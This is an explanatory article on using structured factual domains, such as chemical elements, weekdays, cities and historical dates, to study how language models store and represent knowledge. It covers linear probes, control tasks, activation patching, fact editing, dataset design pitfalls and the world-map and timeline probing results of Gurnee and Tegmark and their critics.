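# Structured factual domains as test cases for knowledge in language models

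## What does it mean to test a model's knowledge with a factual domain?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training consists of making these predictions over very large collections of writing and correcting the errors. In the process, the model learns to reproduce many facts, such as capitals, birth dates and the positions footballers play in, but it contains no list of them that a person could read. To study how the model stores these facts, researchers often pick a test domain, a bounded set of things whose properties they already know, such as the chemical elements or the days of the week. They then compare what they find inside the model with those known properties.

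### One fact on its way through a model

In the fact that magnesium has atomic number 12, magnesium is the entity (the thing the fact is about), atomic number is the attribute, and 12 is the value. A relation is a type of fact that many entities share, such as "has the atomic number" or "is the capital of". Some papers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence).

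In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is" to a model from Meta's Llama family. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each layer then updates every list by adding the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. In Llama 2 7B, a small model by present standards, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

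Only the prompt's last token can draw on the whole prompt, so the model produces its answer at that position. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "12" gets the highest probability, the model answers 12.

Lei and Cooper also applied this output step at each layer to see when "12" entered the 50 most likely tokens. It did so only in the late layers, while spaces and words like "and" entered earlier. Yet the researchers could recover numerical properties of the elements from activations in the middle layers, so the information was present well before the model was close to outputting it.

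### Four claims about the same fact

So "the model knows that magnesium has atomic number 12" might mean several things:

1. The model answers 12 when someone asks.
2. An outside observer can read 12 from the model's activations.
3. The model uses that information to produce its answer.
4. Particular weights store the fact. (Weights are the fixed numbers, set in training, that turn one layer's activations into the next.)

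Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, but a writer can easily establish one and then write as if they had established another. The word "knowledge" does little to prevent this. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that the field has no clear definition of the knowledge a model might acquire, or of the conditions for attributing it.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, said that a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ____". Correct answers are still the usual criterion for knowledge, according to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025). A model may fail with one wording and succeed with another, so Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what it knows. They also warned that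 correct answers may not show understanding, since their best model, BERT-large, could have got its answers from co-occurrence statistics (how often pairs of words appear near each other in text, compared with chance) without "understanding" the sentences.

Asking about a fact in several ways removes some of the doubt about whether a model knows it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) counts a fact as knowledge only if the model has abstracted it from the form in which it met the information; recalling the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorisation. Lei and Cooper wrote eleven phrasings for each style of prompt. Studies of a model's internals mostly use correct answers to select which facts to study. In *RAVEL*, a test set of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) generally keep only the facts that the model under study gets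 right, so that they are explaining correct answers.

### Reading a value from activations

The tool for the claim that a value is readable is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict an attribute from activations. A linear probe for atomic number has the form

ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the activation for an element, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted number. Training picks the w and b that make the squared errors small. Many studies use ridge regression, as Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did for places and dates. It adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme solutions.

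The usual score is R², the share of variation in the attribute that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value and ȳ is the mean of the true values. Suppose the test elements are oxygen (8), magnesium (12) and sulfur (16), and the probe predicts 9, 12 and 14. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared distances of the true values from their mean add up to 32, so R² is 1 − 5/32, or about 0.84. A probe that predicts 12 for every element scores 0, and one that reverses the order, predicting 16, 12 and 8, scores −3.

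The probe must be tested on elements that were left out of its training. With 4,096 weights and some 50 elements, a linear probe can usually fit any set of values, so a good fit on the training elements is uninformative. If each element comes in eleven phrasings and the researcher splits the prompts at random, magnesium will appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe can score well by recognising magnesium. The researcher therefore has to split by element, so that all the phrasings for an element go into the same set.

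Even with a proper split between training and test data, a probe's success can have a simpler explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only which country a city is in, and the probe could then assign every city the coordinates of its country's centre. Most cities would land in roughly the right place, but the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model. To address this, they held out whole countries at a time.

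Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns in training. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because random tags carry no grammatical information, a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

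| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task. But the second column shows that the neural network could have learned almost anything, so its 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a main reason most work on factual domains uses linear probes.

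*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% on random tags with a probe that its other tests had marked as the least able to learn a task by itself, and questioned the assumption that randomness keeps the answer out of the activations. That worry is reasonable, because if an activation identifies a word, a probe can learn to match that word to any label.

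For facts about entities, the control is cleaner, provided the training and test data are also cleanly separated. For the elements, the control assigns atomic numbers at random. Information about the other elements then doesn't help predict magnesium's number, so a probe should do no better than guessing on held-out elements. If it does better, information has leaked. This practice continues in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trains control probes of the same design alongside its real ones.

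### Does the model use it?

A probe score, however well controlled, cannot establish whether the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and nothing in that process ensures that the information the probe detects affects the model's behavior. He cites experiments in which probes could detect a property that was useless for the model's training task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

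To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene by changing activations in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The most common intervention is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a procedure that, for magnesium, would go as follows.

1. Run the model on "The atomic number of Mg is" and save the activations.
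2. Run it on "The atomic number of Al is". Left alone, it should answer 13, the number of aluminium.
3. Run the aluminium prompt again, but at one layer and one token replace the activation with the saved one from the magnesium run.
4. See how far the scores have moved from "13" towards "12".
5. Repeat at other layers and tokens.

If the answer changes to 12, the transplanted activation was sufficient to cause the change. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the same three runs with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, where a successful patch changes the model's answer for the Colosseum's location from Rome to Paris.

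Showing that a component is sufficient does not show that it is necessary. Testing necessity requires the reverse patch, which puts a wrong activation into a run that would have given the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments can disagree. Corrupting one component changes nothing if another can produce the answer without it, and restoring one changes nothing if the answer also needs another that is still corrupted.

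The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching detects only what differs between them. Patching between a prompt about magnesium and one about aluminium reveals the parts of the model that deal with the element. It misses the parts that respond to the words "atomic number", because they do the same thing in both runs. Finding those requires keeping the element and varying the attribute. Swapping a whole activation also carries over everything it holds about magnesium, not just the atomic number. A more precise test changes only the part that a probe has picked out, or swaps one feature. When Huang and colleagues replace the "continent" feature of Paris with that of Tokyo, they want the model to place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French.

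### Is it stored in particular weights?

Activations last for one run, so a claim that a model stores a fact has to be about its weights. Researchers investigate such claims by editing the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one matrix in a middle feed-forward layer as a lookup store. Its input is a vector that identifies the subject (the key), and its output is a vector that carries the subject's properties (the value, in a different sense from the value of an attribute). Their editor, ROME, computes a small change to the matrix so that, for example, the key for the Space Needle produces a vector that makes the model give its location as "Paris", while the other key-value pairs change as little as possible.

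The edits worked, and the authors took this as confirmation that the facts are stored in such layers. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that an edit's success was essentially unrelated to where the original tracing method had placed the fact. A successful edit shows that changing certain weights can change an answer, but it doesn't show that the old answer was stored in those weights.

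### From mixed collections to orderly domains

The first large tests of factual knowledge mixed many kinds of facts. LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues assembled in 2019, drew on four sources. The biggest was a set of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata in 41 relations, including official languages, record labels and the positions of footballers. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these facts on average, against 22% for a baseline that ranked words by how often they were the answer in each relation. Its accuracy ranged from 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" to 24.3% for many-to-many relations. On birth dates, which came from another of the sources, BERT-large scored 1.4%.

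These scores are now out of date. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) lists later extensions of the blank-filling test, which added negated sentences, distractors, other languages and reworded prompts. It also notes that blank-filling can underestimate models that write from left to right, as today's chatbots do. Question-and-answer sets have partly replaced blank-filling.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in 2022 to test their edits to language models. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement, and includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about nearby subjects whose facts should not change. These prompts help distinguish an edit that changed the fact from one that only made the model repeat a sentence. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false value a higher probability than the true one in 96.4% of paraphrases. It still favored the true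 value for nearby subjects in 75.4% of cases, slightly below the unedited model's 78.1%. Meng and colleagues noted that they had not investigated spatial or numerical knowledge.

Many facts in collections such as LAMA are arbitrary. Other facts do not help to predict them, so a model has to memorise each one separately. Nothing else in LAMA implies, for example, that Joe Cocker recorded for Capitol. An element's group in the periodic table, by contrast, is a patterned fact, because one can partly work it out from the atomic number. From about 2023, researchers began to build whole studies on domains full of patterned facts. Gurnee and Tegmark collected places and dates, and Lei and Cooper chose the elements because they are frequent in training text, well defined and quantifiable.

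An orderly domain lets the researcher predict how a model will represent facts before examining it. If a model represents atomic numbers as quantities, magnesium (12) should lie between sodium (11) and aluminium (13). The researcher can also measure how wrong an answer is. For magnesium, 13 is a better answer than 50, whereas one wrong record label is usually no better than another. And a probe trained without magnesium, and so never given 12 as a target, can still predict 12 by interpolation if the model represents the elements in order.

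Five kinds of order come up most often.

| Order | Example | Shape to look for in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Atomic numbers, years | One direction along which the value rises |
| Map | Cities | Two directions that together give a position |
| Cycle | Weekdays, months | A ring on which the last item lies next to the first |
| Tree | Owl, bird, animal | Specific categories nested inside general ones |
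| Table | Elements by group and period | Two coordinates, one for the column and one for the row |

In a tree, the more general term is the hypernym of the more specific one: "bird" is a hypernym of "owl".

The distances between days differ on a line and a circle, and one can measure the difference. If we number the days from Monday (1) to Sunday (7) and place them on a line, Sunday and Monday are six steps apart, farther than any other pair. If we instead place day k on a circle of radius 1, at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), Sunday and Monday are 0.87 apart, the same distance as Monday and Tuesday, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart.

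To look for such a shape, researchers either train a probe to predict the coordinates or plot the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A plot needs more caution than a probe because activations with thousands of dimensions can be viewed from many angles, and some angle may show a ring or a line by chance. The shape is convincing only if the researcher specified it beforehand and it also appears for entities that weren't used to choose the angle.

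## What makes a domain suitable?

Researchers mostly give practical reasons for choosing a domain. Lei and Cooper picked the chemical elements partly for their "quantifiable properties". The interpretability team at Google DeepMind wanted to understand how a model recalls facts about people, and chose the sports that 1,500 athletes play. The task covered only three sports (baseball, basketball and American football), so it "gave us lots of examples per attribute value".

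The right domain depends on the kind of fact a researcher wants to study and the mistakes they most need to rule out. Neither of these two domains could have served the other's purpose, because each atomic number belongs to a single element, so researchers can't collect hundreds of examples with the same answer, and sports have no natural order to study.

### Arbitrary facts, patterned facts and rules with exceptions

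In a later post, the Google DeepMind team defined pure memorisation as a task that "admits no generalisation from previously seen examples to new examples". A model can use earlier examples only to learn how common each answer is. Facts about which team a basketball player plays for are arbitrary in this way, since knowing LeBron James's team does little to help a model predict Donovan Mitchell's.

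Some facts fall between arbitrary and patterned because they follow a rule with exceptions. The team calls learning them "memorisation with rules of thumb" and gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" works for most nouns but a speaker has to memorise "children". The team also describes pairs of facts that are each arbitrary but correlated with each other. If nearly every blue point in a dataset is a circle and nearly every red one a cross, a model can store colour and shape together using less capacity than it would need to store them separately.

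One domain can contain attributes that follow a rule, attributes that follow a rule with exceptions, and attributes that are close to arbitrary. A chemical element's group follows from its atomic number. Its symbol usually starts with the first letter of its English name, but sodium is Na and iron is Fe. The name of its discoverer is close to arbitrary. A researcher therefore has to classify each attribute separately.

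If a domain's facts follow a rule, many entities can share a feature relevant to the answer, and a researcher can look for that feature in the model's activations. If the facts are arbitrary, the entities share only irrelevant features, such as the first name George among athletes. Failing to find order among atomic numbers would therefore be more informative than failing to find it among record labels, which would be unsurprising.

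The DeepMind team chose athletes' sports because the link between an athlete's name and sport looked nearly arbitrary. But a probe given only the last token of the name did better than uninformed guessing, so surnames carry some information about sport. The team set this aside because the model did much better than they thought such cues could explain.

### Values with one right answer

If a question has two right answers and the answer key lists only one, a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports this fault in LAMA, a 2019 collection of fill-in-the-blank tests. For "Germany shares a border with ____", LAMA accepts Poland but marks Denmark wrong.

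To build a replacement, they reviewed 234 relations by hand and discarded two-thirds. They dropped a person's place of residence because it changes, which would favor models whose training text came from the same years as the answer key. The material an object is made from was dropped because Wikidata, the public database behind most of these collections, often lists only the main components. They also dropped relations that covered too many kinds of things, such as "country", which in Wikidata applies to ships, events and websites.

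Questions are also hard to grade when their answers can be correct at different levels of detail. A model that places an event in Texas isn't wrong just because the answer key lists Houston. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) excludes locations for this reason and keeps only four relations about people: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) keeps only the 8 of 46 Wikidata relations in which each subject has a single answer.

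Weekdays and elements need almost none of this pruning, which explains much of their appeal. Measured quantities need a tolerance; for example, in their test set RAVEL, Huang and colleagues accept an answer for a city's latitude if it is within 2 degrees of the true value.

### Enough entities, and enough for each value

A classification probe can't predict a class that was absent from its training data. RAVEL has 3,552 cities on 6 continents and in 158 countries, or about 592 cities per continent and 22 per country. On held-out cities, linear probes of Llama 2 7B reached an accuracy of 0.96 for continent and 0.78 for country. On held-out verbs, they scored 0.00 for past tense. Every verb has its own past tense, so the probe had no training examples of the held-out ones, and its score is not evidence about the model.

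The same probes scored 1.00 on all three attributes when Huang and colleagues tested them on new prompts about entities in their training data. Splitting by entity prevents this leak, which accounts for the whole score for past tenses. Having many entities per value doesn't alone guarantee success, though. RAVEL has 12 colours for 563 physical objects, and the colour probe reached only 0.49.

A domain with one entity per value can still be suitable if the values are numeric and ordered, because a regression probe can interpolate between them.

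The values should also be about equally common. In LAMA's relation between places and continents, 72% of the answers are Antarctica, because random sampling from Wikidata brought in many small islands. A model could score 72% by always answering "Antarctica". Wiland and colleagues cite earlier work in which always choosing the most common answer beat some leading models on certain relations. In their own dataset, each answer within a relation occurs equally often.

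### Names and answers that tokenise cleanly

LAMA could test only answers that are a single token, and models differ in how they split words. One version of BERT has a token for "togo", while another splits "Togo" into "To" and "go". Wiland and colleagues checked 194 country names and found that a single-token rule would discard 32% of them for one BERT tokeniser, 27% for another and 88% for the RoBERTa models. These tokenisers are old, but any name longer than one token still causes the problem. A researcher who compares several models this way can use only the answers that are single tokens in all of them, and these may be an unrepresentative set of short, common names.

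Their remedy was to score whole sentences. A model that writes from left to right assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of a sentence is the sum

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

The researcher fills a template with each possible answer, sums the log-likelihoods of the tokens in each sentence, and takes the sentence with the highest total as the model's choice. In an illustration from the BEAR paper, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, while the versions with Bandar Seri Begawan and Thimphu score −7.1 and −8.4, so the model is correct. This method allows answers longer than one token, which earlier tests excluded. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) still builds on BEAR and lists this among BEAR's advantages.

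Sentence scores only partly solve the problem for work on activations. A researcher who wants to read one activation per entity has to choose a token, usually the last one of the name, and the model may have combined a three-token name differently from a two-token one. The DeepMind team could give a simpler account of how the model combines names for athletes with two-token names than for the rest. Answers can also span several tokens. For attributes with very many values, such as longitude, Huang and colleagues trained their probes on the first token of the answer, which is only the leading digit if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits.

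### Values that the name doesn't give away

The answer to a factual question can sometimes be guessed from the subject's name, as with the company that makes the Apple Watch. Wiland and colleagues removed such cases by comparing the spelling of each subject with its answer. People's names give subtler hints. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored a fact about the author, or because the name sounds Swedish. The wording of the prompt can also suggest an answer. A model may give London as the birthplace of an invented Adam Doe because London often follows "was born in".

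They examined the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They estimated that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the fact. Meng and colleagues had based their account of where facts are stored on these 1,209 items.

This affects findings about a model's internals as well as its score. Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of recalled facts, shortcut answers and guesses, and ran causal tracing on each. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a prompt and restores one activation at a time. For recalled facts, the effect of restoring activations peaked clearly in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, while for shortcut answers no position was decisive. When the researchers mixed the three sets in roughly equal parts, the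 average showed the peak again, although about 67% of the sample was not recall. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the same mechanism produced every answer.

A small set of possible answers makes guessing easy even when the name gives no hint. *Inside-Out* (2025) sorts relations by whether they are hard to guess. It counts a person's spouse as hard to guess but not their profession, because there are few professions and a model can guess a common one. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) applies the same scheme to 24 relations and keeps four that are both hard to guess and well defined: a product's maker, a musician's record label, a book's author and a person's spouse.

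This criterion suits the study of arbitrary facts but needs adjusting for patterned ones. An element's group should be predictable from its atomic number, because that regularity is the reason for studying it. The researcher has to exclude answers that come from the spelling of a name such as "magnesium", or from the frequency of each group.

### Facts the model knows, and the cost of checking

Studying how a model stores facts is of little use if the model never learned them, so Lei and Cooper restricted their study to facts they were confident the model knows. The usual check is whether the model answers correctly, but a model can also guess the right answer.

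The DeepMind team gives an example. Suppose a model doesn't know the sports of 1,000 athletes and picks one of three at random each time. About 333 will pass as known. If the model really knows another 1,000 athletes, the filtered set has 1,333 members and a quarter of them are lucky guesses. In general, with K known entities, U unknown ones and k equally likely answers, the share of lucky guesses is

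(U/k) / (K + U/k)

With 20 possible answers instead of three, it falls to about 5%.

To reduce the problem, the team kept an athlete only if the model put more than 50% of its probability on the correct sport. An undecided model gives each sport about a third, so those guesses would not pass, but confident guesses still can. Suppose that for 300 of the athletes the model doesn't know, the surname leads it to put 60% on one sport, and that sport is correct half the time. Then 150 guesses pass. These 150 athletes are a biased sample because their sports match what the model predicts from their surnames. Names and sports are therefore more strongly correlated in the filtered set than among athletes generally, and a probe for sport can do better by using names.

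Several researchers have tried stricter checks. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They accept that some guesses will pass. The rule is strict only when the attributes are few or hard to guess. If the model has a one-in-three chance of guessing each attribute, about 111 of 1,000 unknown entities pass when there are two attributes and about 407 pass when there are four, which is worse than the single question about sport.

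Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. This filters out random guesses but not shortcuts, because a model that guesses from a Korean-sounding name can give the same answer to every paraphrase. So they added checks for name and prompt cues, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model had memorised the fact. After this filtering, 191 distinct facts remained for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. They admit that their filters let some shortcuts through, and that models also seem to use name cues for subjects that aren't people, for which they had no filter.

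Filtering can also discard facts that a model stores. *Inside-Out* describes cases in which a model ranks the right answer above every other candidate but almost never produces it, even over many samples. A test based on one answer would label these facts unknown.

Models tend to know facts about entities that people often write about, so selecting facts that a model knows favours famous entities. The version of RAVEL for Llama 2 7B keeps the 800 of 3,552 cities on which the model is most accurate. Wiland and colleagues preferred entities with Wikipedia pages in several languages, to avoid obscure ones such as Umber Island near Antarctica. Both choices are sensible, but the findings may hold only for the facts a model knows best.

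### Attributes that vary separately

If two attributes are correlated, a probe trained on one may be detecting the other. A researcher can measure the correlation from the true values before running any model.

For the first 50 elements, the set that Lei and Cooper used, a straight line fitted to atomic number predicts an element's period (its row in the periodic table) with an R² of 0.89, but its group (its column) with an R² of only 0.002. So if a model represented atomic number along one direction and nothing else about the elements, a linear probe for group would fail, but one for period would still score well, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents periods. A good score for group is therefore much better evidence that the model represents something besides atomic number.

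A domain with correlated attributes can still be useful, since a researcher may want to study how a model handles related attributes. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose attributes that are related to different degrees. For example, a city's country determines its continent but not the reverse, while latitude and longitude are only weakly related.

### An order stated in advance

The risk of finding a shape by chance depends on the number of entities. Seven points in random order around a centre can form 360 different cycles, ignoring the starting point and direction, so the weekdays have a 1 in 360 chance of appearing in the right order. The chance is 1 in 3 for the four seasons and about 1 in 20 million for the twelve months. Searching through more views increases the risk. Someone who looked through 100 unrelated views would have about a 24% chance of finding at least one with the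 weekdays in order.

Lei and Cooper wrote formulas for seven candidate shapes for the elements and compared them with controls that included shuffled atomic numbers and prompts about plain numbers. They concede that testing shapes chosen in advance may oversimplify what the model does. Such testing also can't reveal a shape that wasn't among the seven.

### Where the criteria conflict

No domain meets every criterion, because some of them pull in opposite directions.

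| Domain | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Undisputed values, a known cycle | Only seven entities |
| Elements | Settled values, several kinds of order | One entity per atomic number, closely tied attributes |
| Cities | Thousands of entities, positions on a map | Unambiguous names |
| Athletes' sports | About 500 athletes per sport on average | Any order; protection from lucky guesses |
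| Spouses | Answers that are hard to guess | Any order; repeated values |

A probe tested on one held-out weekday has six others to train on. More prompts don't help, since they only add new wordings about the same seven days.

City names can be ambiguous. There is a Paris in Texas and a Birmingham in Alabama, and a larger sample includes more small places that share a name with somewhere else. Adding the country to the prompt removes most of the ambiguity, but it also reveals the continent and much of the information about latitude. Keeping only famous cities reduces the ambiguity and makes it more likely that the model has learned the facts, but it also makes the sample less representative.

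For arbitrary facts, having fewer possible answers gives a probe more examples of each but makes it easier for the model to guess correctly. If the fact is which of three sports an athlete plays, the probe has hundreds of examples of each sport, but the model has a one-in-three chance of being right by luck. Asking for a person's spouse nearly eliminates lucky guesses, but almost every answer occurs only once, so the probe can't learn anything that would carry over to a new person.

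### A checklist

A researcher who is considering a domain could work through these steps before training a probe:

1. List every value with its source. Drop facts that have several right answers, change over time or allow different levels of detail.
2. Try to predict each attribute from the other known facts, without a language model. Use the result to classify it as arbitrary, patterned or a rule with exceptions.
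3. Count the entities for each value, and work out the score for always giving the commonest answer. If most values occur once, use a numeric attribute and a regression probe.
4. Run every name and answer through the tokeniser of each model. Report how many entities this excludes.
5. Train a baseline on the spelling or tokens of the name alone. The probe on the model's activations has to beat it.
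6. Ask the model for each fact in several wordings. Where the domain allows, put invented names through the same filter: any that pass are guesses, and their number gives an estimate of how many real entities passed by luck.
7. Compare the entities that pass with those that fail, for example by Wikipedia page views, and limit the conclusions accordingly.
8. Predict each attribute from each of the others using the true values. Treat a high R² as a warning that a probe may confuse the two.
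9. Write down the expected order and the controls before looking at any activations, and keep count of the shapes and views tried.

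## How do models represent dates, sizes and places?

Dates and places meet most of the criteria on that checklist. Thousands of them are well known, their values are numeric and mostly undisputed, and researchers know beforehand what order to look for. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models. Those models are now several generations old, but researchers have continued to repeat, extend or dispute the study.

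### Six datasets

Three of the datasets contain places and three contain people, works or events with a date. For the world dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark took cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and dropped any whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with at most 350 from each decade. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

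They ran each name through the model and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. For each layer they then trained a ridge regression probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. These are the R² scores on held-out names, 60% of the way through the layers:

| Dataset | Entities | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
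| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. The Pythia models, an older open family, did much worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that this was because Pythia had trained on less data, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

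Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probes for world places and historical figures on Llama 2 7B and got almost the same scores. In a test set of about 6,000 places, half of the predictions fell within about 760 km of the true location, which is accurate enough to distinguish Spain from Poland but often not Madrid from Barcelona. For historical figures, half of the predicted years of death were within 95 years of the correct one.

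Gurnee and Tegmark also probed the models with small neural networks, which can detect curved patterns that a linear probe misses. The networks raised R² by at most about 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so the models seem to encode this information linearly.

Asking for the latitude and longitude of a place before naming it hardly affected the probe's scores, which suggests that the model computes a rough location whenever it reads a place name, even without being prompted for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals had a somewhat smaller effect. For headlines, the probe did better on a full stop added after the headline than on the headline's last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

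### What the names give away

Some of these scores could come from the spelling of the names. About a quarter of the world place names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't read the token of a state name, but the new names still contain the state.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much can be predicted from the names alone. Its baseline uses only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, without the model's activations. It reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. These scores are high for a method based only on spelling, so 0.88 is less impressive than it looks. Even so, the probes on Llama 2 explained 63 to 77% of the variation that the baseline did not.

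For New York, the spelling baseline did about as well as Llama 2 70B. The baseline scored 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, against 0.36 for the 70B model and 0.22 for the 7B model. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a predictor can use those to match the 70B model's score. The 70B model's improvement over the 7B model is therefore not good evidence for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities.

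### Holding out a region or a period

A probe could also locate cities well if the model represented only their countries, so Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries, a much harder test than holding out random cities.

Suppose the activations contain a separate feature for each country and nothing else about location. If a researcher holds out random cities, including Seville, the training data still include many other Spanish places. The probe learns to output Spain's coordinates whenever the Spain feature is present, so it places Seville in Spain. If the researcher holds out every Spanish place instead, the Spain feature never occurs in training. The ridge penalty keeps that feature's weight at zero, and the probe places Seville roughly at the average location of all the training places.

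To do better than that, the probe needs something that Spanish places share with places elsewhere. This could be a position on a map, with Spain between Portugal and France, or a coarser label such as "Europe" or "Mediterranean".

To score this test, Gurnee and Tegmark used what they call proximity error. For Seville, it is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to the real Seville than Seville's own predicted location is. Random predictions give 0.5. The results for Llama 2 70B were:

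| Dataset | Block held out | Error with random hold-out | Error with block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Holding out a period made little difference. A missing century usually has another on each side, so the probe only has to interpolate. Holding out a country more than doubled the error, which still stayed far below 0.5. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots of the predictions, the held-out countries lay in roughly the right direction but not in the right place.

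They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned geographical features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert these into degrees. This reading fits another of their results. When they gave the probe more and more principal components, starting with the first few, it put the entities in the right order long before it could predict their exact values. When they held out one type of entity at a time, such as natural landmarks, the error for the 70B model on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the same directions seem to encode location for both cities and lakes. They admitted that a hierarchy of coarse labels could still explain their results.

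Holding out a whole continent removes many of those coarse labels too. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and R² for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.89 on random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, both worse than guessing the mean. For places in the Americas, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees, where 180 would be the opposite side of the Earth.

Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods with about equal numbers of people and held out one at a time. R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The errors were largest at the two ends, with a median of 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. For the three periods in between, the median was 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years on random splits. But the middle periods are an easier test, because a guess near the middle of the range can't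 be very far wrong there. So the small effect of holding out one century in the earlier study shows that the probe can interpolate between periods, but not that it could extend the timeline beyond the dates it was trained on.

Barenholtz calculated how much of the original score could have come from country labels by giving each place the average coordinates of its true country. This scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above the 0.88 of the probe on Llama 2 7B. A probe could therefore score 0.88 without any information about where a place lies within its country. For years of death, knowing only the right century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

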